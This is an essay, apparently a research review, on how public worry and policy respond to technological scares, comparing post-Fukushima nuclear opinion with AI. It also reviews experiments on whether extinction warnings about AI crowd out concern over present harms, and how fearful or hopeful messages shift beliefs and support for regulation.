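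The Ipsos questions also mixed belief with policy. Respondents who had heard of the accident had to choose between two statements, and 69% chose the one saying that all nuclear plants were vulnerable to deadly events and that "we should stop all plans to build nuclear plants anywhere". The other said that the accident was isolated and that building should continue. Neither suited people who thought all plants were vulnerable but wanted better ones, and there were probably many of them. In Japan, 52% of opponents said the accident had turned them against nuclear power, yet 71% of Japanese respondents supported modernising it.

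GlobeScan's *Opposition to nuclear energy grows* (2011) drew on questions the firm had asked since 2005, so it did not depend on people's memory of their earlier views. It interviewed 23,231 people in 23 countries for the BBC World Service between July and September 2011. Opposition to building new reactors had risen significantly in most of the countries it had tracked, but the Fukushima accident had little visible effect in Britain and the United States. The earlier measurements may have been up to six years old, so other events could have contributed to the rise.

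In *The Fukushima Accident and Public Perceptions About Nuclear Power Around the Globe*, Bauer, Gylstorff and colleagues (2019) mainly sought to explain the differences between countries. They assembled opinion data from more than 23 countries between 1996 and 2016 and tested a simple model in which the accident reduced support for nuclear power. The model explained little beyond a link with how far each country depended on nuclear power. This fits GlobeScan's results, in which people in different countries reacted very differently to news of the same accident.

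### How long the fall lasted

Carbon Brief's *Poll* reports that British support for nuclear power fell but returned to its earlier level later in 2011, and that Ipsos judged the changes in world opinion temporary. A short dip in spring would explain why GlobeScan found so little effect in Britain that summer.

Support for nuclear power recovered more slowly and less fully elsewhere. When Ipsos repeated its global survey, support had risen from 38% to 45%, according to NS Energy. Opponents still outnumbered supporters in 16 of the 24 countries. Only about a quarter of Germans supported nuclear power, up slightly from 21% in April 2011.

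The American record is longer, as Gallup has asked the same question about nuclear energy since 1994. Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* reports 61% support in March 2025, one point below the 2010 record. Supporters outnumbered opponents in the years just after Fukushima. A majority opposed nuclear energy only in 2016, five years after the accident, when cheap gas had made energy a less pressing concern. Gallup suggests that inflation since 2021 may have helped support recover. If so, energy prices influenced American opinion more than the accident did.

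Gallup (2026) asked a different question in March 2026 and found that 46% of Americans wanted the country to put more emphasis on nuclear power, up from 37% in 2013 and 32% in 2019. *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (Brenan, 2026) also reports that the shares wanting more solar and wind power have fallen over the past five years, so the rise in support for nuclear power does not simply reflect a warmer view of all energy sources. Bisconti Research (2026), a polling firm that specialises in nuclear energy, found that about three-quarters of Americans support nuclear power, a record.

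Support is weaker for nearby reactors. In the same Gallup survey, 53% of Americans opposed building a nuclear plant in their area. That is down from 59% in 2007, but Gallup did not ask the question in the nineteen years between, so its figures cannot show how Fukushima affected local opposition. A government that took general approval as consent to a particular site would overestimate its support.

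### A phase-out law and two other responses

Germany's government turned the reaction into law within months, helped by an existing plan. In *After the Fukushima Dust Settled*, van Hoeve notes that Angela Merkel's government had reversed an earlier phase-out only half a year before the accident, then reinstated it. The new law closed several reactors immediately and set dates for closing the others by 2022. Because Merkel was returning to a policy that many Germans already favoured, it is hard to attribute the whole change to the accident.

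News coverage is another possible cause. *Fukushima effects in Germany?* combined an analysis of German media coverage with repeated surveys of the same people, and found that both coverage and attitudes changed after the accident. Media researchers Hans Mathias Kepplinger and Richard Lemke compared leading newspapers and television news in Germany, Switzerland, France and Britain, and found enormous differences in how much they covered Fukushima, according to the European Journalism Observatory. These differences might help explain why Germany and Britain responded so differently. Alternatively, German editors may have covered the accident heavily because nuclear power was already a bitter political issue there.

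Support for the law was narrower than dislike of nuclear power. In the Ipsos survey of April 2011, 79% of Germans opposed nuclear energy, but in GlobeScan's summer survey only 52% supported closing all the country's plants. The two firms used different samples and questions, so the gap is approximate, but many Germans seem to have disliked nuclear power without wanting to close every plant.

By 2022 Germany faced an energy crisis because Russia had cut its gas supplies after invading Ukraine. The government let the last three reactors run a few months past their deadline and closed them in April 2023. In a poll for the broadcaster ARD that month, 59% of Germans called the nuclear exit wrong, so twelve years after the accident the law no longer had majority support. Euronews' *Kernenergie* (2026) reported in November that experts were still asking the government to change course, but reopening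 a closed reactor is much harder than keeping a working one open.

The British government, by contrast, ordered a quick review of reactor safety and then went on with its plans for new plants. Public support for nuclear power dipped and recovered while policy stayed the same. If ministers had cancelled the programme in the spring of 2011, they would have been responding to a mood that had passed by the end of the year.

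Japan's government also decided to phase out nuclear power, but it never wrote the plan into law, and later governments abandoned it. In July 2026 the government set targets for replacing up to five reactors by the 2040s and as many as 14 by the 2050s. According to nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026), these are the first numerical targets for replacing reactors since the accident. The accident happened in Japan, so the strength of the original fright cannot explain why its phase-out ended sooner than Germany's.

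Opinion and law can therefore last for very different lengths of time. In Britain, opinion moved and recovered without any change in policy, while in Germany a law stayed in force after most people had turned against its result. The German phase-out lasted partly because the statute set fixed dates and partly because each closure was hard to undo, and neither reason had much to do with public opinion by 2023. Switzerland may be heading for a similar mismatch. Its voters approved a ban on new reactors in 2017, and SRF's *Atomkraft* now reports growing acceptance of building them. Whether AI laws survive a change of mood will likewise depend on more than public opinion when legislators passed them.

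### Differences between nuclear scares and AI

Fukushima happened on a known date, so pollsters could compare opinion before and after it. AI has had no single accident of that kind. People hear about it through a stream of product launches, warnings, lawsuits and security incidents, and a new alarm can begin before the last one has faded. Pollsters would have trouble deciding when an AI scare started and which story caused it, so they would struggle to measure how long it lasted.

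People also disagree far more about how much harm AI could do. Engineers can count reactor meltdowns and estimate the resulting deaths, which gives critics and supporters of nuclear power some common ground for judging whether the public overreacted. Researchers have no comparable record for an AI catastrophe. Nuclear war is a closer parallel, because nobody can estimate its probability from past cases either. But Lauriola and colleagues could at least note that experts generally considered a nuclear escalation in Ukraine a remote possibility. AI experts agree less about extinction risk. So when worry about AI falls, it is hard to tell whether the public has regained a sense of proportion or become complacent.

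AI also changes faster than nuclear power, with systems changing a great deal within a year or two. A reactor in 2025 was much like one in 2011, so Gallup's respondents were judging roughly the same technology in both years. If concern about AI returned to an earlier level, people would be giving the same answer about much more capable systems, so the effect of a scare would not necessarily have worn off.

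Like nuclear power, AI needs large buildings that neighbours may not want. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that seven in ten Americans oppose building an AI data centre in their area, a larger share than oppose a nuclear plant. Residents can object to a data centre because of its effect on their surroundings without having a view on whether AI threatens humanity, so this opposition could continue after worry about AI itself had faded.

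## Whether one worry crowds out another

In Downs's cycle, public interest in one problem usually fades around the time another begins to alarm people. Perhaps the new danger pushes the old one out of their minds. If so, a war or a recession could lower worry about AI without changing anyone's view of AI. Warnings about extinction could also reduce concern about harms that AI already causes, such as fraud and biased decisions, and critics of those warnings often say they do.

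### The finite pool of worry

The finite pool of worry is the hypothesis that more worry about one danger leaves less for others. The psychologist Elke Weber popularised it in research on climate change. In *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006), Weber traces the idea to a 1991 paper by Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer. She thought people needed to feel more alarm about global warming, but cautioned that this might reduce their concern about other risks.

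Weber's main evidence came from a study in which Hansen, Marx and Weber gave farmers in Argentina the same planting decisions twice, the second time with a forecast of unfavourable weather. Each time, the farmers rated their worry about politics, climate and prices from 0 to 10. With the forecast, their worry about climate rose and their worry about politics fell, although nothing about Argentine politics had changed. Farmers who worried more about politics also tended to worry less about climate, with correlations of −0.50 and −0.47 in the two rounds. But the farmers gave all these ratings within one exercise. After reading a bad forecast, a farmer might rate politics lower because it seemed minor by comparison, without worrying about it any less.

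Johnson and Tversky's experiments suggest that a new worry should increase existing ones rather than crowd them out. Reading one sad story raised people's estimates of many unrelated dangers. If this effect is stronger than the crowding out predicted by the finite pool hypothesis, a frightening year in world politics would raise worry about AI.

People sometimes attribute any decline in worry to crisis fatigue, but the term also covers two processes that don't involve competing dangers. One is numbing, in which people react less to each new alarm about the same danger. The other is news avoidance, in which people stop following the news, often because it upsets them. People who avoid the news may miss the latest warning about AI and still be as worried about AI as ever.

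### Climate beliefs during the pandemic

Evidence from recessions gave the idea of a finite pool of worry some early support. Climate Strategies' *How to engage people with climate change in times of COVID-19* describes an analysis of more than 155,000 survey responses from 28 European countries between 2008 and 2017. Concern about climate change tended to fall in hard economic times, especially when unemployment rose. The analysts attributed this to the finite pool, but concern may also have fallen because people who feared for their jobs thought more about what climate policy would cost them.

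Covid-19 was a better test, because it arrived suddenly and for reasons unrelated to climate policy. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (*Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, 2021) had surveyed 2,777 people online in April 2019, using quotas to match the UK population on characteristics such as age, region, education and past votes. In June 2020, after three months of lockdown, 1,858 of them answered the same questions again.

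Respondents' beliefs about climate change barely moved. Answers to three of the four questions about how serious it was did not change significantly. The fourth asked about the respondent's own family, and the average answer fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Answers to four of the five questions about whether climate change was real and caused by people shifted slightly towards acceptance. All of these shifts were below the usual threshold for a small effect. In the middle of the lockdown, 55% of the sample considered climate change the bigger threat to the world's future and 33% chose Covid-19. For the UK's future, the two were almost level.

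A third of the original sample did not return, and other events could have offset the pandemic's effect. Between the two surveys, Britain had mass climate protests and legally committed to net-zero emissions. Evensen and colleagues doubt that these mattered much, since only 3% of respondents said they or a relative had joined the youth climate strikes, while the pandemic affected everyone.

A more serious limit is that the survey measured beliefs. A person can worry less about climate change and still think it is just as serious, so the results do not directly test a hypothesis about worry. The researchers called for measures that focus more on feelings.

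### Worry and attention

In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) asked people directly how worried they were and measured attention separately. Their data, described in a 2020 poster (*A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?*), came from about 15,000 survey responses collected in Beijing, Shanghai, Milan, Rome, New York and Dallas between December 2019 and August 2020, another 5,000 from a representative American sample in April 2020, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles.

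As worry about Covid-19 rose, people paid less attention to climate change but did not worry less about it. Those whose worry about Covid-19 increased tended to become more worried about climate change too. This comparison follows the same people over time, so the link does not simply reflect anxious people worrying more in general.

The survey effects were small. According to the supplement to *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?*, an early version of the paper, each one-unit rise in the logarithm of daily Covid-19 cases was associated with a 0.01 rise in worry about climate change and a 0.01 fall in how much people thought about it. How often they discussed it did not change significantly. These results are evidence against a large drop in worry but, on their own, only weak evidence that attention is limited.

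The clearer evidence on attention comes from tweets. Evensen and colleagues found that, among almost 124 million tweets from the UK, the share containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% in the year to February 2020 to 0.064% in the following months. Their survey panel's beliefs stayed almost the same over that period.

People have limited time to read the news and newspapers have limited space on the front page, so more attention to a virus leaves less for the climate. Worry doesn't take up time in the same way, because people can stay worried about several things without thinking about them. Surveys mostly measure how worried people are once reminded, since the question itself brings the subject back to mind. Worry about AI could therefore look steady in the polls throughout a war, even if voters stopped raising AI with their representatives. A politician who relied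 on the polls would overestimate the salience of AI, meaning how much it weighs in people's political choices.

### Evidence on the other side

The strongest contrary evidence also comes from Twitter. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025) analysed nearly 24 million tweets about climate change from 2018 to 2022, and found less fear, anxiety and other negative emotion when Covid-19 surged. The link was strongest in 2020 and weakened over the next two years, and it held after the researchers allowed for media coverage, natural disasters and political events. People may have become less worried about the climate, or the most anxious may have switched to tweeting about the virus, leaving calmer people to discuss the climate. Surveys that question the same people repeatedly avoid that problem, so they deserve more weight here.

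Other surveys suggest that one worry can spread to others. Gong, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Threats of COVID-19 arouse public awareness of climate change risks*, followed people in China and found that those who saw more risk in Covid-19 became more aware of climate risks. A general negative mood accounted for part of the link, which is consistent with Johnson and Tversky's work. In *The Effect of Coronavirus Exposure on CEO Perceptions of Climate Change*, CEOs' average rating of climate risk also rose, from 3.57 out of 5 before the outbreak to 4.03 after Covid-19 became a pandemic.

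War is a harsher test of whether one worry crowds out another. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) reports a telephone survey of 2,014 Ukrainian adults in autumn 2023. Just over half said the war had completely changed their lives. Of this group, 56% were highly worried about extreme weather linked to climate change, compared with 44% of those least affected by the war. The gap remained after adjustment for age, sex and region. However, these people had not been surveyed before the invasion, and some may have been thinking of environmental damage from the war itself.

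A crisis may lower support for a costly policy even if people remain worried about the problem, but the evidence is divided. Błaszczyk and Dyczek cite an experiment by Genschel and colleagues in which Europeans supported climate policies less after a message that mentioned Covid-19 or Russian aggression than after a message about climate alone. They also cite Rinscheid and Koos, who found that the war in Ukraine did not reduce Germans' willingness to support climate action.

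### Headlines about extinction and about present harms

If worry is a finite pool, people who read that AI might destroy humanity should become less concerned about biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this "distraction hypothesis" in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in total.

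Study 1 had 3,000 American participants in February 2024, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans in June. All participants came from Prolific, the paid research website that Lauriola and colleagues also used, and nobody could take part twice.

Hoes and Gilardi showed participants five headlines with short introductions, about either extinction risk, present harms or AI's benefits, while a control group saw none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style between the groups' headlines would not affect the answers.

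Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be if it happened. The table shows how reading about extinction changed these ratings. The adjusted p-value is roughly the probability of seeing a difference this large by chance, corrected for the many tests the researchers ran.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
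|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause extinction-type harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
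| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower ratings of present harms. Six of the seven estimated effects on those ratings were positive, though only one was clearly distinguishable from zero. In Study 3, which measured capability, likelihood and impact, participants rated present harms as more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read, and rated the impact of both about equally.

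The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the perceived impact of present harms in Study 2, which had a p-value just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. It is the largest effect in the table and is what the distraction hypothesis predicts. When a larger sample answered the same question in Study 3, there was a small change in the other direction, so the fall was probably due to chance. But only Study 2 included Britons, and the article does not establish whether they reacted differently.

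Study 2 also measured people's feelings about AI and their support for rules on it, but the article's main results cover only beliefs about capability, likelihood and impact. These results therefore don't show that extinction headlines leave support for a law against biased algorithms unchanged.

The experiments also cannot show the effect of months of coverage. Everyone who took part in 2024, including the control group, had already lived through the extinction warnings of 2023, so the experiments measured the effect of five more headlines. If the earlier coverage had lowered concern about present harms, it would have done so equally in every group, and comparing the groups would not have revealed it. Participants also answered immediately and were asked about each kind of harm. In ordinary life, an article about extinction takes the place of another article, and readers may never see one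 about a biased hiring tool.

### The distraction objection

The dispute began in earnest in 2023. That June, a *Nature* editorial, discussed in *Big bang, low bar*, asked people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Hoes and Gilardi's results count against this as a claim about what individual readers worry about.

The objection is much harder to dismiss when it concerns institutions. Parliaments have limited time for AI bills, and foundations have limited money. Warnings about extinction from famous scientists and company heads can take up much of both. Executives may also prefer debating a future catastrophe to debating rules for the products they sell now. Present harms could then get fewer laws and less funding even if voters remained as concerned about them as before. No headline experiment can refute this, and the pandemic evidence that attention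 is limited makes it more plausible.

Researchers have not settled whether one worry crowds out another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. The paper treats Hoes and Gilardi's findings as evidence that one worry does not distract individuals from another, but leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

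The best reply is that the objection depends on several causal steps, each of which needs evidence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) goes through them. Critics argue, for example, that talk of extinction creates hype and draws investment into AI. But ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the growing concern about extinction. Even if the talk did attract money, that would not necessarily reduce work on present harms. The paper concedes that executives who resist regulation and promote self-regulation could distract from those harms. It adds that rules for present harms may reduce the chance of a catastrophe, in which case the two causes would not always compete.

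Limited attention also does not determine which subject loses out. During the pandemic, Sisco and colleagues found that more attention to Covid-19 went with less attention to climate change and terrorism, but more to the economy and unemployment, which the virus was affecting. Extinction warnings could similarly draw attention to AI as a whole and away from unrelated subjects.

Google searches before and after the burst of extinction coverage in spring 2023 provide a rough check. Searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" were about 1.0 and 0.5 standard deviations higher in the months after the coverage than in the months between ChatGPT's release and the coverage, while searches for lethal autonomous weapons were 0.5 lower. Interest in AI of every kind was growing, so the rises alone prove little. After an adjustment for general interest in AI, a rise of one standard deviation in searches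 about extinction risk was associated with a fall of 0.3 in searches about copyright and 0.1 in searches for "AI ethics", with no clear change for algorithmic bias. Copyright is therefore the best candidate for displacement in these data, though an unmeasured cause could explain the link.

Funding also continued. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. It had given the group $570,000 over five years in 2021. Foundations often plan grants months ahead, so any shift in priorities might have appeared later.

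The evidence from government agendas is mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job loss, so extinction risk does not seem to have crowded them out. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November, however, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction. The organisers said that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to handle present harms. Because a summit has a limited number of sessions, this is the clearest case of one subject displacing another, though only in a single forum.

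Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who had once made the distraction argument, admitted in 2025 that he had been wrong. He thought events had not supported the separate version about advocacy groups and policy either, since campaigners on safety and on ethics had often benefited from each other's work. This is one critic's judgement, and the searches, grants and agendas described above cover only 2023.

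### Numbing and news avoidance

Alarm can also fade without a rival danger. Taylor (1991), in *Asymmetrical Effects of Positive and Negative Events*, reviewed evidence that people react more quickly and strongly to bad events than to good or neutral ones, and then do more to dampen the reaction and sometimes erase its effects. This pattern could help explain why Italians became less afraid of nuclear war within months of the invasion of Ukraine, but it concerns recovery from a single event. To show numbing, researchers would have to find that people reacted less strongly to a second or third alarm than to the first.

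People may also worry less because nothing bad has happened to them. Weber describes an experiment with two decks of cards, one that always paid $9 and one that paid $10 nine times out of ten and otherwise nothing. Among people who read the odds, 72% chose the certain $9, compared with 24% of those who learned the odds by drawing cards. A rare bad outcome counts for less when people learn from experience, because most of their recent draws have gone well. Someone who uses a chatbot every day without harm is in a similar position, and knows of catastrophe only through warnings. Weber adds that a rare event has an outsized influence just after it happens, so a serious AI accident could quickly reverse the effect.

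Taking action can lower worry too. Weber calls this the "single action bias". People worried about a risk tend to take one protective step and then stop, even when further steps would help. American farmers concerned about global warming in the early 1990s typically changed their irrigation, changed how they sold their crops or lobbied the government, but rarely did more than one of these. Voters who have backed one AI law might likewise feel that they have done enough. Weber's examples are farmers and radiologists, so applying the idea to voters is a guess.

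Direct evidence of fatigue with AI warnings would require asking the same people about AI repeatedly as the warnings accumulated. None of the studies described here did that in 2025 or 2026. Hoes and Gilardi showed each person headlines only once. *From catastrophic to concrete*, by the European think tank CFG, argues that messages centred on extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation. But people who were never persuaded would not mobilise either, so this does not show fatigue. The repeated alarms of 2026 would be a good opportunity to test for it properly.

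News avoidance is easier to document. In the Reuters Institute's latest survey, 42% of respondents across 48 countries said they sometimes or often avoid the news, up from 29% in 2017 (Richter, 2026, *Bad News Overload?*). *Digital News Report 2026* (Reuters Institute, 2026) describes "anxiety, disengagement, and cynicism" alongside openness to new sources. The previous year's report found avoidance at 40%, with 39% blaming the news's effect on their mood and 31% feeling worn out by the amount of it (Singh, 2026, *Why 40% of people are avoiding news worldwide?*).

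These figures suggest that the people most upset by bad news are among the most likely to stop reading it. Headline experiments pay people to read, so they probably overstate how much a wave of frightening coverage would change the views of the whole public. The figures cover all news, though, and "sometimes" may mean an occasional evening off, so they do not show that four in ten people miss every warning about AI.

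## Experiments with frightening and hopeful messages about AI

Experiments that pay people to read overstate how many people alarming news reaches, but they do show how a message affects someone who takes it in. Researchers have run several such experiments on AI, with messages ranging from a single sentence to three full articles. Some asked only whether people trusted or liked AI afterwards. The more useful ones also asked how dangerous they thought AI was or what governments should do about it, so they can show whether feelings, beliefs and policy preferences change together.

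### Fear, hope and faith in regulation

For a master's dissertation at Oxford, Roniger randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles about AI or to a control group that read none of them. All three articles said that AI was advancing quickly and warned that future systems could cause a catastrophe if people misused or lost control of them. The fearful article covered only these dangers, the hopeful one gave more space to promising work on reducing them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

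The fearful article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. On a seven-point scale of extinction risk, 9% of the fearful article's readers chose the top rating, "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. They were a third as likely as the control group to choose the lowest rating. Readers' fear accounted for most of the effect. They also found the fearful article less credible, which reduced its effect.

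Support for regulation followed a different order. Respondents said whether they would back a federal agency that regulated AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles raised support above that of the control group, and readers of the hopeful article supported the agency most on average. But the differences between the three articles were not statistically significant, so the study does not establish that hope wins more support than fear. Readers who felt more afraid supported the agency more, and feeling hopeful did not explain the hopeful article's result. That article seems to have done well because its readers found it more credible and were more convinced that regulation would work.

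A long-standing theory of fear appeals explains why that conviction might matter. In communication researcher Kim Witte's 1992 version, the extended parallel process model, readers of a frightening message first judge how bad the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems small, they ignore the message. If it seems large, they become afraid and ask whether anything would work against it, and whether they could do that thing. If they answer yes to both, they try to control the danger, for example by giving up smoking. Otherwise, they try to control their fear by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or deciding that the messenger is exaggerating.

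Unlike a smoker, who can quit, an ordinary person cannot make an AI system safe, so the effective response has to come from governments or companies. Someone who is frightened of AI but thinks officials are incompetent has little reason to support a new agency. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the American message-testing firm Engagious, describes this doubt. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to show their reactions as they listen. Liberals in the firm's August groups liked specific safety rules, but some worried that companies would flout them or that the government would enforce them badly.

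The theory only partly fits Roniger's results. The fearful article dealt only with risks, yet its readers still supported the agency more than the control group did. Perhaps the survey question supplied a solution by comparing the agency to one that Americans already know. Roniger did not randomly assign people to believe that regulation works, so those who already favoured an agency may have been readier to say that it would succeed. Roniger wrote only one article for each emotional tone, so some other difference between the articles could explain the results. Roniger also cautions that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

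The results changed again when participants were asked about pausing some AI development for six months. The fearful article had the strongest effect, and readers who felt hopeful were less likely to support a pause. This makes sense, since readers who have just learned that safety work is going well have less reason to want one. The same hopeful article could therefore increase support for an agency while reducing support for a pause.

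Other experiments have measured fear directly, though without asking about policy. Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026), in *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, ran two preregistered experiments in Germany, with 862 and 868 people. In the first, participants read an article about a chatbot that answered patients' questions better than doctors. One version emphasised progress, and the other emphasised uncertainty, harm and accountability. The progress version increased trust in AI. In the second, participants read an article about AI and labour shortages, reported their emotions, and then talked to a chatbot about an unrelated subject, brain–computer interfaces. Those who read the progress version were less afraid and so judged the chatbot more favourably. The effects were modest, and the samples were probably too small to detect weak indirect effects reliably.

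Fear does not always make AI seem less useful. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Expertise and emotion*, showed 102 Chinese students invented social media posts that criticised AI. The more emotional posts led students to see AI as more useful and easier to use, which contradicts the affect heuristic's prediction. The posts also affected their anxiety about AI. The sample was small and all the posts were negative, so the result may not hold elsewhere, but it is a reason not to infer what people believe about AI from how anxious they feel.

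### How far beliefs and policy preferences moved

The largest comparison of good and bad news about AI appeared in the journal *Science Communication* in 2025. In May 2024, the researchers surveyed 3,165 Americans from an opt-in panel that matched the census on age, gender, education, region and race. Everyone first read a short definition of AI, and the control group read nothing else. A second group then read a 426-word mock news article, "The Benefits of AI: Better Lives for Us All", which said AI would bring more accurate diagnoses, more efficient work, safer streets through facial recognition and personalised teaching. A third group read a 405-word article that covered the same subjects negatively, warning for instance that students might no longer learn to write.

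Participants then answered questions on seven-point scales. The negative article lowered their expectations of AI's effects on jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life by 0.80 points on average, while the positive article raised them by 0.40. The negative article also made people more likely to say that AI's risks outweigh its benefits (a shift of 0.67), and the positive article moved them the other way by 0.24. The paper reports the same two figures, with identical p-values, for support for developing AI further, so one pair may be a copying error.

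The effect on support for federal regulation was much smaller. The negative article increased support by 0.21, and the positive article did not change it. The negative article, but not the positive one, also reduced people's trust in science by 0.22 and made them more likely (by 0.31) to agree that scientists should understand all the potential problems before releasing more AI applications.

These estimates may be distorted because the researchers ended the survey for anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the article, while the control group had no article to read. The two article groups may therefore have contained more patient readers. The strength of the message also mattered. In an earlier study by Bingaman and colleagues, 55% of people who saw a one-sentence warning supported developing AI, compared with 58% of those who saw no message. The warning article, which covered several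 dangers in a few hundred words, had a clearer effect, though the experiment cannot show which danger was responsible.

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) tested how 2,142 Americans responded to messages about AI's environmental impact. Some read that AI reduces energy use and helps to cut emissions. Others read that its energy use rivals that of whole countries. Half the readers of each message saw it attributed to a scientist, and half to a journalist. The table shows each message's average effect compared with no message, on scales that mostly ran from −100 to 100.

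| Outcome | Positive message | Negative message |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI is good for the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Belief that AI is good for humanity | +1.8 (not significant) | −10.5 |
| Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies | −4.2 (not significant) | +5.4 |
| Support for subsidising AI-enabled heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |
| Intention to use AI in future | −0.6 (not significant) | −9.3 |
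| Preference for an AI-enabled thermostat | +11.2 | +2.3 (not significant) |

The source of the message made almost no difference. The messages shifted environmental beliefs a great deal, and the negative message also made people gloomier about AI's effect on humanity, which it was not about. Support for regulation barely moved by comparison. In their abstract, Brodeur and colleagues state that positive messages lowered support for regulation, but in their results they treat that fall as not significant (p = 0.069). The rise after negative messages was significant (p = 0.027) only on a one-sided test, which counts only effects in the direction the researchers had predicted. A two-sided test would give about 0.054, just above the usual cut-off.

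The two experiments agree closely when their results are expressed as a percentage of the scale. The negative messages shifted the beliefs they addressed by about 13% in the *Science Communication* experiment and 15% in the environmental one, but shifted support for regulation by about 3% in both. Support may have moved less partly because it was already high. In the environmental experiment the control group's average was 42 on a scale that ended at 100, so many respondents had little room to become more supportive. In Engagious's first focus groups, people also backed six specific AI policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A campaign that doubled the number of worried voters might therefore win few new supporters for a law.

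The exception was support for subsidising AI-enabled heating and cooling, which rose by 15 points after the positive message, nearly three times the rise in support for regulation after the negative message. The positive message described energy savings in buildings, which the subsidy would pay for, while the negative message described AI's energy use in general. People may change their view of a policy mainly when a message has just shown them how that policy would help. This would fit Roniger's finding that confidence in regulation mattered for supporting it.

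Messages about specific misuses of AI can also raise support for strict measures, though the evidence is thin. In *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), support for a moratorium on AI was 0.23 higher among people who read about deceptive uses of AI in campaigns than in a comparison group (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.43), so the true effect could be close to zero.

### Collaborative robots and the missing neutral group

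In *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle (2026) gave each of 1,150 people from Germany's working population one of six mock newspaper articles about robots that work alongside people. Each article had a headline, three to five sentences and the same picture. The articles covered workers' autonomy, safety or job security, with a positive and a negative version for each topic. One positive article claimed that assembly robots reduce accidents.

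Participants then rated the risks, benefits and overall value of working with such robots, and the slant of the article affected all three ratings. More unusually, it also affected how people combined risks and benefits into an overall judgement. Among those who had read a positive article, perceived benefits added about the same amount to a robot's value however risky people thought it was. Among those who had read a negative article, benefits added less the more risk people saw. For example, someone who had just read about injuries and thought a robot was risky might give it little credit for making work easier.

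If this holds for AI in general, a frightening news story could raise perceived risk and also make later good news less persuasive. But Brauner and colleagues ran a separate regression for each type of article, and a pattern that appears in one regression but not the other is weak evidence that the two types differ. They also had no neutral group, so the positive articles could have produced the whole difference by reassuring people. The experiment did not ask about rules for workplace robots.

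### Alarming content, alarming words and real incidents

Critics often object when journalists write that an AI system "thinks" or "decides". *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether describing AI in human terms changes opinions. Americans in the study read packets of articles. One set of packets covered chatbot-style language models, and another covered the recommendation systems behind shopping and video sites. Each set came in two versions with the same content, one that described the systems in human terms and one that did not.

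A fifth packet, called "Doomsday", contained excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and major social harms from AI. The researchers included it to check that a single reading session could change opinions at all. One excerpt compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. Of the 815 people whose answers the researchers analysed, 97 read this packet. All of them had passed a comprehension test by answering at least seven of nine questions correctly.

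Changing the wording had little or no effect on opinions, but the Doomsday packet did change some of them. After reading it, people took a more negative view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence that testing could make AI safe. Bayes factors, which measure the strength of the evidence for a change rather than its size, were about 147,000 to one for the first change (overwhelming evidence) and 37 to one for the second (strong evidence).

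The data favoured little or no change in how much responsibility people assigned to users or developers when AI causes harm, and in whether they expected AI to replace human work. The results for several other questions were inconclusive, including whether people thought humans might lose control of AI. That is surprising for a packet about catastrophe, but a group of 97 may have been too small to reveal a modest shift.

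Unlike the comparison of wordings, Hou and colleagues' Doomsday study compared readers' answers before and after the packet, instead of comparing them with the answers of people who had read something else. A reader who guessed what the researchers expected could have changed their answers to match. The survey also asked different questions about safety testing before and after the reading, in the same order for everyone, so some of the fall in confidence could have come from the questions. The shift on society's prospects is easier to trust, because that measure was a single question about whether AI's impact was positive or negative.

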